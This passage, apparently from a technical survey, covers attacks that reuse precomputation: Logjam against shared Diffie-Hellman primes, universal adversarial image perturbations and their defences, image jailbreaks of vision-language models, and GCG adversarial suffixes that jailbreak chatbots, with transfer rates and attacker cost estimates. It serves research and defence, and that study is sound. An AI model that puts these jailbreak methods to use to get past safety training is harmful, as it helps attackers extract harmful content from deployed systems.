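Browser makers responded by refusing short primes, at first those under 1024 bits. Adrian and colleagues advised server operators to switch off export-grade keys and move to primes of at least 2048 bits, which they estimated would require about a billion times as much precomputation as 1024-bit primes. They recommended elliptic curves as the best long-term solution. These replace multiplication modulo p with an operation on the points of a curve, and the number field sieve doesn't work there because nobody knows a useful way to split a point into small factors.

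Giving every server a different prime would also have stopped the reuse, much as a salt does for passwords. STREWS, a European web-security project, lists generating new parameters for every installation among the Logjam team's recommendations. The paper itself gives this advice for software that has to keep using 1024-bit primes. It was not the main remedy, for several reasons.

A fresh prime, like a password salt, does little to protect a single valuable target. At 512 bits it adds only a week of computation for the attacker, and an agency whose machine can handle one 1024-bit prime a year could still choose whose prime to attack.

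Fresh primes are also easy to get wrong. Good practice is to use a "safe" prime, one for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. Of roughly 70,000 different values found in the scans, about 4,800 were not safe primes, and nine were not prime. Some servers combined a poorly chosen prime with short secret exponents, which let Adrian and colleagues recover the complete exponents of 159 servers without the number field sieve.

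Whoever generates a prime can give it a hidden structure that makes logarithms easier for them to compute and is hard for others to detect. Researchers demonstrated this for 1024-bit primes in 2016 with academic computing resources. Kjörling (2016) pointed out in *constructing and exploiting trapdoored DH/DSA primes for 1024-bit keys is feasible* that the demonstration doesn't show that anyone has done this in practice. Still, a client can't easily check an unfamiliar prime during a connection, while experts have time to examine a standard one.

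Separate parameters do not always prevent an attacker from reusing work. Every RSA user has a different number to factor, but Bernstein describes a 1993 method by Coppersmith whose precomputation can be reused for any numbers of roughly the same size. The precomputation takes L(2.006) operations, after which each number takes L(1.638), compared with L(1.901) for factoring one number alone. Those counts leave out the work of accessing enormous memories, and Bernstein says it is unclear how large the numbers must be before such methods help.

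Many developers planned to keep sharing primes by adding an extension that lets browsers and servers choose among a few well-known primes of 2048 bits or more. This follows Bernstein's advice to make even the first break infeasible.

### Precomputation in security definitions

Most elliptic-curve users also share parameters, because they rely on a few standard curves. The question of how much precomputation helps an attacker against a shared curve came up two years before Logjam, in a dispute about what it means to call a system secure.

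Under the usual definition, a system has b-bit security if no algorithm running in time 2^b breaks it with high probability. Bernstein and Lange (2013) pointed out in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that this definition counts the time to run an attack but not the time to find it. The definition therefore allows an algorithm to contain a table that nobody could ever compute. Aaronson related Logjam to the same idea in complexity theory in *NSA in P/poly*. P/poly is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with the help of stored advice, however long the advice took to produce.

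Bernstein and Lange showed that, by this definition, several standard systems fall well short of the 128 bits of security usually claimed for them. For elliptic curves, leaving precomputation out of the count divides the exponent by 1.5, so an attack on the 256-bit curve P-256 takes about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128. For RSA, it divides the exponent by only 1.16. They emphasize that users have nothing to worry about, because constructing these attacks would take far longer than the ordinary attack. They object that the definition treats infeasible attacks as feasible, and that no uniform correction will fix this because the size of the error differs between systems.

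They considered four changes to the definition and recommended two. The first measures an attack by the chip area it occupies multiplied by its running time, so that storing an enormous table adds to the total. The second requires that an attack be constructible, which excludes attacks that exist mathematically but that nobody can find. They acknowledge that some existing proofs might no longer hold under the new definition. The work of Unruh and of Coretti and colleagues on salting, by contrast, does not count the work of precomputation. This overestimates attackers who couldn't carry out the precomputation, which is acceptable in a proof of security but doesn't help estimate the resources an attacker needs, where the difference between 89,000 core-hours and 45 million core-years matters a great deal.

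Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2018), in *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, took both storage and precomputation time into account. They studied generic attacks, which use only the group operation (multiplication modulo p, or its counterpart on a curve) and would work in any group. If the group has N elements, the attacker stores S bits and then spends T steps on each target, success with probability ε requires, up to logarithmic factors,

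ST² ≥ εN.

A known attack reaches this limit. The attacker takes S walks of T steps through the group, where each step depends only on the current element, and stores the endpoints with their logarithms. The walks cover about ST elements. At each step, a new walk from the target has about an ST/N chance of landing on one of these elements, or about ST²/N over T steps. Once it does, it follows the old walk to a stored endpoint, and the attacker can work back to the target's logarithm. The attack depends on walks merging, which wastes space in a password table.

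When S and T are equal, each is N^(1/3), or about 2^85 for a 256-bit curve, which matches Bernstein and Lange's figure. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan also proved that the precomputation for such an attack must take at least about N^(2/3) steps, or 2^171, far more than the 2^128 needed to break one key directly. Limiting storage to 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes, makes the attack even less useful, because each key would then take about 2^98 steps after a precomputation of about 2^158. Sharing a 256-bit curve is therefore reasonable unless someone finds an attack that exploits something specific to elliptic curves.

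The theorem doesn't guarantee this for prime numbers, since the number field sieve isn't generic and relies on factoring numbers into small primes. For a 1024-bit prime, the generic limit with S and T equal is about 2^341 steps per target. Adrian and colleagues estimate that the number field sieve takes 30 core-days per target, or roughly 2^52 clock cycles.

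## One image perturbation that fools a classifier on most inputs

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations, each of which fools a classifier on most photographs. There was no obvious reason why work spent on one photograph should help an attacker with the next, because photographs have no shared parameter like the prime that many servers use and that Logjam exploits.

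### How the algorithm works

The fooling rate of a perturbation v is the share of images whose labels it changes. The size of v must stay under the limit ξ, and the team measured that size in two ways. The first is the largest change to any pixel value, capped at 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The second is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), capped at 2,000. An average photograph's size is about 250 by the first measure and 50,000 by the second, so each limit is about 4% of that size.

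The attacker needs full access to the network and a sample of images, and starts with v = 0. For each image x in the sample, the attacker

1. checks whether x + v already gets a different label from x, and if so moves on;
2. otherwise finds the smallest extra change that pushes x + v across a decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the network's label switches;
3. adds that change to v;
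4. if v now exceeds the limit, replaces it with the closest perturbation that doesn't.

After each pass, the attacker measures the fooling rate on the sample and either stops or makes another pass. Under the pixel limit, step 4 cuts any change larger than 10 back to 10. This can undo some of the changes made for earlier images, and Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that the process is not guaranteed to reach its target.

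Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbation from 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, which left at least half the categories without an example, still changed more than 30% of labels on new images. Processing the same images in a different order produced a different perturbation, nearly at right angles to the first, so a defender who learns to recognize one pattern hasn't necessarily blocked the others.

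Shafahi and colleagues found a faster method, which adjusts v in small steps to raise the network's average error over batches of images. It caps each image's contribution so that one image with a very large error can't dominate the average. On the network Inception-v1, with 5,000 images and ten passes, the original algorithm took 9,856 seconds and lowered accuracy on new images from 69.7% to 40.7%. The faster method took 482 seconds and lowered it to 19.8%. On a second network, VGG-16, the faster method took 953 seconds. In the cost model, F is therefore 8 to 16 minutes of computing, and m is one addition per pixel.

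### Fooling rates and transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks on 50,000 images that they hadn't used to compute the perturbations. The table gives the fooling rates in percent under the pixel limit. Each row is the network they computed the perturbation on, and each column is the network they tested it on. The rows are ordered by how well the perturbation transfers on average, from best to worst.

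| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

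An attacker who has the target network changes 78% to 94% of labels (82% to 90% under the Euclidean limit). An attacker who has to use another network as a surrogate changes 39% to 74%, depending partly on the surrogate. A perturbation from VGG-16 changed at least 55.8% of labels on every other network, while one from GoogLeNet changed at most 46.2%.

On average, the success rate falls from 84% on the original network to 52% on a different one, so an attacker needs about 1.6 times as many attempts per success. That difference is small compared with the 40-fold difference between the GPT models and Claude that Zou and colleagues found with text suffixes. The fooling rate slightly overstates the attack's success because, as Shafahi and colleagues note, it also counts images that the network used to get wrong and now gets right. All six networks date from 2015 or earlier.

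### Why one direction works on many images

The smallest change that alters an image's label is perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, a direction called the normal. If the normals near different images pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation could do little better than random noise.

Random noise does badly because an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the normal of any decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical picture, ten times the limit they set for universal perturbations. On CaffeNet, noise of length 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%.

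To find out what the normals had in common, the team computed them for many images, put them side by side in a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how strongly the collection extends in each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values decline slowly for a matrix of random directions but dropped quickly for CaffeNet's normals, which means that most of the normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

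The team tested this explanation with a random direction from the subspace formed by the 100 strongest directions. A perturbation of length 2,000 in that direction changed the labels of 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise. The algorithm reaches 85% because it searches for the best direction instead of taking a random one. Having so few useful directions would also explain why a few hundred images are enough to find some of them. The same group later proved, in *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), that small universal perturbations must exist when the curvature of the decision boundaries meets certain conditions.

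Shared normals explain only part of the effect. GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed images one of a few labels, although the algorithm was not designed to target them. The team suspects that these labels occupy large regions of image space, so that many images pushed in the same direction end up in the same region.

### What an attacker gives up for universality

A universal perturbation can't fool more images than perturbations of the same size chosen separately for each image. For any limit ξ,

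max over v of P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≤ P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for some v],

where k(x) is the label of image x and v ranges over all perturbations with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ. On the left, the attacker must choose v before seeing the image, and on the right can choose it afterwards. The proof is short. If the universal perturbation fools an image, then at least one perturbation within the limit fools that image, namely the universal one. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation fools practically every image that any perturbation can fool.

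Suppose that a classifier separates cats from dogs with a flat boundary, that half the pictures are cats, and that every picture lies at distance 1 from the boundary. An attacker who can move each picture by up to 1.5 can push them all across by choosing a separate perturbation for each. A single perturbation moves every picture the same way, so it can turn cats into dogs or dogs into cats, but not both. It therefore fools at most half the pictures, even though the normals to the boundary are all parallel, which is the most favourable case for sharing a perturbation.

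On undefended networks, universal perturbations and perturbations computed separately for each image both fool the classifier on almost every input. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, changing each pixel value by at most 8. A universal perturbation cut the network's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%, and separate perturbations cut it to zero. The two kinds differ more clearly in size. On ImageNet, earlier universal attacks changed pixel values by up to 10, while a change of 2 is often enough to do considerable damage if the attacker computes it for the particular image. The difference is larger still in Euclidean length. The smallest perturbation that changes a typical picture's label has a length of roughly 50 (the 20,000 needed for random noise divided by the square root of 150,000), which is a fortieth of the universal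 limit.

Requiring a particular wrong answer restricts an attacker further. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the output at all, while a targeted attack has to produce the output the attacker chose. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) observes that an untargeted attacker can settle for whichever wrong answer is easiest to reach, as the algorithm did with GoogLeNet's few favoured labels. The best targeted attack therefore can't succeed more often than the best untargeted one, and a targeted universal attack also has to use the same perturbation on every input.

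This second gap can be very large when the output is free text. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) attacked four open vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. It computed universal images meant to make the models mention a chosen phrase, then used a separate program, AnyAttack, to turn each image into faint noise on ordinary photographs. The noise changed 66.4% of 6,615 replies, but the attacker's content appeared in some form in only 50 of the 6,615 (0.76%), and word for word in two. Almost all the unchanged replies came from BLIP-2, whose answers never changed.

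Liu and Lao acknowledge that turning the image into noise erases part of the phrase, so a better method might narrow the gap. They argue that the 60% to 80% success rates in earlier work on universal images mix up disturbing a reply with controlling it. Only control helps someone who wants a chatbot to display a particular web address.

### Defences against universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend the network by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them to about half the training images and continued training for five more passes through the data. When they computed a new perturbation for the retrained network, the fooling rate had fallen only from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round raised it to 80.0%, and further rounds didn't help.

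Their ten perturbations stayed fixed while the network adapted to them. In universal adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues instead update a single perturbation throughout training. After each small change to the network's weights to lower its error on perturbed images, they make a small change to the perturbation to raise that error. This doubles the training time, but a faster version computes both changes together and takes barely longer than ordinary training.

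They compared the result with networks trained on perturbations computed separately for each image, in either one step or seven. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the table, the per-image perturbations come from a strong 20-step attack.

| Training | No attack | Universal perturbation | Separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Per image, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
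| Per image, seven steps | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |

Universal training nearly eliminates the universal attack and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than two points. But an attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each picture still reduces the network's accuracy to 17.2%. Like a password salt, universal training keeps the attacker from reusing work across targets but doesn't prevent an attack on any single target. Seven-step training protects against both attacks to some degree, as the inequality would suggest, because a network that resists every perturbation of a given size also resists the universal ones. It takes about four times as much computation as universal training and lowers ordinary accuracy by eight points.

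The inequality compares the best attacks of each kind, so a weak per-image attack can still lower accuracy less than a universal perturbation does. In another of their measurements, the network with one-step training kept 95.2% accuracy against a one-step attack computed separately for each image, but only 51.0% against a universal perturbation. The one-step attack is a poor one, as the zero in the table shows. When a universal attack beats a per-image attack, the tester should look for a stronger per-image attack.

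On ImageNet, the usual size limit for universal perturbations is 10. Shafahi and colleagues knew of no network that could resist perturbations of that size made separately for each image, but training against universal ones was still feasible. It raised AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while lowering its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. ResNet-101, a larger network, reached 74.4% accuracy under universal attack, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

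Mummadi and colleagues found that ordinary per-image training was surprisingly effective against universal perturbations but reduced accuracy more than necessary. They instead train on an upper bound on the universal risk that is tighter than the per-image risk, which can be obtained by making small groups of images share a perturbation. As the group size increases from one image to the whole dataset, the value moves from the per-image risk to the universal risk.

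All these results depend on the attacks that the researchers tried, whereas the goal of certification is a proof. An ordinary certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the limit changes the label of a particular image. A certificate against universal perturbations guarantees that no single perturbation changes more than a certain share of the labels in a set of images. Zeng, Shi and colleagues worked on proving such guarantees, and *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) deals with training networks to satisfy them. The universal guarantee is weaker and easier to meet, but it may give no protection to an individual image. In the example with cats and dogs, one can prove that no single perturbation fools more than half the pictures, even though an attacker can fool any one of them.

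### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

Attackers can also use universal images to jailbreak vision-language models, since anyone can attach the same image to any harmful request. One might have expected these images to transfer between models, because perturbations had transferred well between classifiers and suffixes between language models.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models, each of which joins a vision network to a language model through a small connecting network. An image computed against one model always worked on that model, across many different requests, and took fewer than 500 steps to find. An image computed against eight models together worked on all eight and took no longer to find. Neither kind of image had much effect on any other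 model, even one with the same vision network or the same language model.

The exceptions were closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models with identical starting points, three of which had received extra training data. An image computed on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the others' replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the fourth itself. Further training also weakened the attack. An image computed after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. An image computed on eight near-copies of a target transferred strongly, except to a model whose connecting network had gone through a separate first stage of training, but an outside attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

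Schaeffer and colleagues report that their serious efforts to create transferable image jailbreaks mostly failed, though they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. They suggest that the attacker may have too many images to choose from. There are about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, compared with around 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The search therefore easily finds an image that exploits peculiarities of the models it targets, even when it targets eight at once.

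*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which distinguishes attacks on a network's input from attacks on its internal representations. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its intermediate results in a rotated form. Any change to the input affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the intermediate results, the first network's output shifts by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions and the δ that does most damage to the first network, the second shift is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as the first. With H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the second shift is equally likely to help or hinder the attack.

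Experiments on real networks fit this account. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and computed universal perturbations that caused inputs from one category to be classified as another. Perturbations of the pixels transferred well between classifiers, but most perturbations of the internal layers didn't. They also computed text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from a collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Their success rate on the other models in the collection ranged from zero to 100%, so these models aren't immune to transferred attacks in general.

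In their view, text is the real input to such a model, and an image only changes the language model's internal representations. This is not mathematically exact, since the attacker does change pixels. But it fits the finding that transfer failed when the connecting network had a different training history. It also predicts that images should transfer between models with closely aligned representations, which Gupta and colleagues also observed.

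### Where image attacks stand in 2026

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report a universal image that was computed on a single open model and does transfer to others. They restricted the search so that the image couldn't rely on fine pixel detail, which is roughly in line with the argument about too much freedom. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that other models complied with. The older attack is an earlier kind of universal jailbreak image.

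| Requests and models | No attack | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6 | 41.5 | 71.1 |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0 | 5.6 | 52.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1 | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| Mixed requests, three commercial models | 20.0 | 11.5 | 32.3 |

The older attack did no better on average than no attack, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. The new one clearly transfers between open models, but the picture accounts for only part of the effect. The attack also puts fixed wording around the request, and on AdvBench that wording alone raised compliance from about 6% to about a quarter on the four models where Cui and colleagues tested it.

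The commercial result is much weaker. The three models were small and inexpensive (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku), and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. A gain of 12 points under those conditions is poor evidence that one image could jailbreak a leading model.

Attacks that change what a model sees transfer far better than attacks that change what it is willing to do. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph so that models describe a scene the attacker chose. They compute the change on three open vision networks and never query the target. With a per-pixel limit of 16, the attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Halving the limit reduced the average success rate on six of the ten from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning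 didn't reliably help the models, and on GPT-5.5 a high reasoning setting raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. When the team used GPT-5.5 to screen for unsafe pictures, the alterations cut its detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1%.

The difference probably arises because models trained on similar pictures represent a market scene in similar ways, whereas how a picture leads to a harmful reply depends on how each model connects vision to language. Nie and colleagues found similar representations in the late layers of their surrogates and of two open target models.

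Their perturbations aren't universal. An attacker can reuse an altered photograph with other models and other questions, but has to make a new perturbation for each new photograph. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a single perturbation against CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures with captions, and claims that it also works on new data, models, domains and tasks. Still, *LAMP* (2026), which develops universal perturbations for tasks with several images, calls their application to multimodal language models limited.

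The results of Nie and colleagues also allow a rough comparison of how much computation each success takes. AnyAttack, the program that Liu and Lao used, needs one long training run and then produces noise for each new picture with very little computation. On the same ten commercial models it succeeded 2.1% of the time, so an attacker would need about 48 pictures per success, compared with 1.3 for the newer method. AnyAttack is older and uses different surrogates, so reuse accounts for only part of the difference. However, the newer method runs 300 optimization steps for every picture. If that takes more than about 37 times as much computation as one run of AnyAttack, which seems likely, AnyAttack still uses less computation per success for an attacker who doesn't mind which pictures work. An attacker who needs one particular picture to work has to run the 300 steps.

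## Adversarial suffixes that work across prompts and language models

The text equivalent of a universal perturbation is a short string that an attacker finds once and then attaches to any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) called these strings universal triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for triggers that made the small, specialized language models of the time produce an output the attacker had chosen. Four years later, Zou and colleagues used a similar search to jailbreak chatbots.

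### Universal triggers

Write f for the model, t for an input, a for the trigger and y for the output the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger that minimizes

E[L(y, f(a; t))],

where the loss L is a number that falls as the model comes closer to producing y, and E is the average over inputs drawn from a dataset. Someone attacking a single input would leave out the average.

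The search has to swap whole tokens. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers gives a rough estimate of how replacing the token would change the loss. The program makes this estimate for the whole vocabulary at each position in the trigger, keeps the most promising replacements, and repeats on new batches of inputs.

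Three words placed before a film review lowered the accuracy of a model that labels reviews as positive or negative from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive reviews. One word lowered it to 46% and ten words to 13%, so longer triggers work better, though they are also easier to notice.

A second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word made one model label 99.43% of the pairs where one sentence did follow from the other as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues computed their trigger words on two models and also tried them on a third, which represented words differently. The third model's accuracy on those pairs fell by an average of 90 points, slightly more than the drop for the two models attacked directly.

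The attack transferred because certain words in the training data occurred mostly in contradictions, and all three models had learned to rely on them. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by choosing words through counting alone, without gradients. Three of the words most strongly associated with contradictions each cut one model's accuracy to below 4%. For anyone who has the dataset, the one-time work of preparing this attack is therefore close to zero.

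Transfer was weaker for triggers meant to force a particular answer from a model that answers questions about a passage. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model used to compute it, and 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% of the time on three others. Computing the trigger on two copies of the source model with different random starting points raised the rates on the other models to 28.9%, 33.5% and 7.3%, but lowered the rate on the source to 34.4%.

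Wallace and colleagues also produced a six-token trigger for GPT-2, an early text generator, using the version with 117 million weights. The trigger led to explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples from that version and in 58% of samples from the version with 345 million weights. GPT-2 had no refusal training for the trigger to overcome.

### The greedy coordinate gradient attack

A jailbreak needs a different objective, because a harmful request has many possible answers. Zou and colleagues chose a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, since a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. They had considered targeting one exact reply, but this would tie the suffix to a single request. If the target were only an agreeable first word, a suffix could achieve it by making the model drop the request and talk about something harmless.

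For a request r, a suffix s and a target opening y of H tokens, the loss is

L(r, s) = −log p(y | r, s) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | r, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

with the sum running from i = 1 to H. If the model would produce the opening with a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1.

The search, which they named greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, starts from an arbitrary suffix. At each step, the program

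1. uses gradients to draw up a shortlist of replacement tokens for every position;
2. picks a random sample of single replacements from the shortlists and computes the true loss for each;
3. keeps the replacement with the lowest loss.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance and testing replacements only there. With the same number of candidates tested at each step, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta, produce an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG.

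To make the suffix universal and transferable, Zou and colleagues replace the loss for one request with a sum over many requests and several models:

minimize over s: Σⱼ Σᵢ Lⱼ(rᵢ, s),

where rᵢ is the i-th request and Lⱼ is the loss on the j-th model. They used 25 requests and up to four models. The program begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25.

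Zou and colleagues report the size of the search but no computing hours or prices. They tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one request on one model. To find a universal suffix for 25 requests, the program evaluates each candidate on up to 25 of them, for a total of at most 6.4 million evaluations. On one model, a universal suffix therefore takes less computation than separate suffixes once the attacker has more than 25 requests, provided that it works as often. Adding a second model doubles the computation for the search. Once the search is done, each new request takes one query, lengthened by the suffix, which was 20 tokens in these experiments.

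### Separate suffixes and shared ones

Zou and colleagues measured success on two open models whose weights they had. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 99 | 56 |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to compute it | 100 | 88 |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98 | 84 |

The success rate was only two to four points lower on new requests. Surprisingly, the shared suffix did much better than separate ones on Llama-2. The best separate suffixes can't do worse than a shared one, by the same inequality as for images, so the search for separate suffixes must have stopped well short of the best. An attacker could presumably have beaten their 56% success rate by attaching the shared suffix to every request. With AutoPrompt, separate suffixes did better on the same model, as expected, succeeding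 45% of the time, compared with 35% for a shared suffix on new requests.

These figures therefore don't readily show how much effectiveness a suffix loses by being universal, because they reflect both how well each search went and how vulnerable the model is. Figures from different studies are even harder to compare because the test requests and definitions of success also differ. *HarmBench* (2024) was an attempt to make the measurements comparable by covering 18 attack methods and 33 language models in one evaluation.

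Suffixes optimized for a single request rarely become universal. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to compute 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests separately on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They then tried all 2,000 suffixes on all 20 requests, and about 1.4% of the 40,000 combinations worked.

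Results varied widely around that average. In their wider experiments, some suffixes worked on many requests, and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. An attacker who can run many searches may therefore find a widely useful suffix by keeping the best result, although minimizing the summed loss over several requests is more direct.

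### Transfer to the commercial chatbots of 2023

For the transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues computed two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent, and its third row shows the better of the two Vicuna suffixes.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
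|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

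The paper gives slightly different figures for the last row elsewhere, including the "up to 84%" in its introduction. The PaLM-2 column also uses a looser test of success than the others, because the team looked at eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

Adding Guanaco as a surrogate model raised the attack's success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes worked very well on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long string and output a request for clarification.

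The 2.1% figure for Claude applies only to Claude 2. On Claude 1, the attack succeeded on nearly half the requests. Zou and colleagues noticed that newer models seemed harder to attack but warned against concluding that safety training was solving the problem. They suspected that Claude's chat interface also screened requests with a separate filter.

The last row counts up to four attempts per request, so it overstates the per-attempt success rate used in the cost formula. On GPT-3.5, an attacker with many requests who uses only the joined string needs about 1.3 queries per success. Trying the other strings after each failure raises this to at most 1.9 but succeeds on more requests. On Claude 2, an attacker needs about 56 queries per success with the best single suffix and nearly 190 when trying all four strings.

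These averages suit an attacker who doesn't mind which requests succeed. Zou and colleagues set GPT and Claude to give the same reply every time, so repeating a failed query would have achieved nothing. An attacker with one particular request has to change something. On GPT-3.5, one member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and got nearly all of them through. At the US minimum wage, 30 seconds of work costs about six cents.

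A longer search did not always give a better suffix. Over the 500 steps, the loss on the surrogates fell quickly and then levelled off, while success on the commercial models rose in the first half and declined afterwards. Late in the search, the search was apparently fitting the suffix to peculiarities of the surrogates. Wallace and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that deleting tokens from a trigger always weakened it on the source model but could strengthen it on another, in one case raising the success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. An attacker therefore can't tell when to stop the search without trying the suffix on some other model.

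### The attempt to repeat the transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models. They repeated the search with three of the surrogate combinations that Zou and colleagues had used, and computed three suffixes for each. They reported how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies, so compliance that occurred without an attack didn't count as a success. They judged the replies with Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content, because the earlier method of checking for certain phrases was unreliable.

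The results depended strongly on how developers had trained the target model. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model to favour replies that a person or another model preferred. The others had learned to refuse by imitating example replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. On three of the six (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B), the transferred suffixes added nothing on average. The suffixes transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, but little to OpenChat-3.5-7B, which was also in that group.

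Meade and colleagues also tried computing suffixes on the preference-optimized models, but this often failed even though they had the weights. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the average gain was 4 points, and two of the three suffixes produced no harmful replies after 24 hours of computing. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions in either direction. These failed transfers are weak evidence about transfer, since a suffix that barely works on its own model is unlikely to work on another, but the results do show that attackers can't rely on the method.

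These failures also raise the one-time cost, F. If only one search in three produces a usable suffix, F is on average the cost of three searches. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours for lack of resources, and argue that even 24 hours took more computation than an average attacker could afford.

Meade and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for a suffix computed directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Luck may explain part of the gap, because the 84% comes from a single suffix and Meade and colleagues found large differences between searches on the same model. The two teams also used different requests and different tests of harmfulness. Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset of the original requests, after noting that 25 of the originals contained the word "bomb".

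They did not claim that the earlier measurements were wrong. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and allowed that companies might have patched their models in the meantime. They claimed only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-optimized models, not that none exist. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and its abstract describes the triggers as "not consistently transferable", where the earlier abstract had "not universal".

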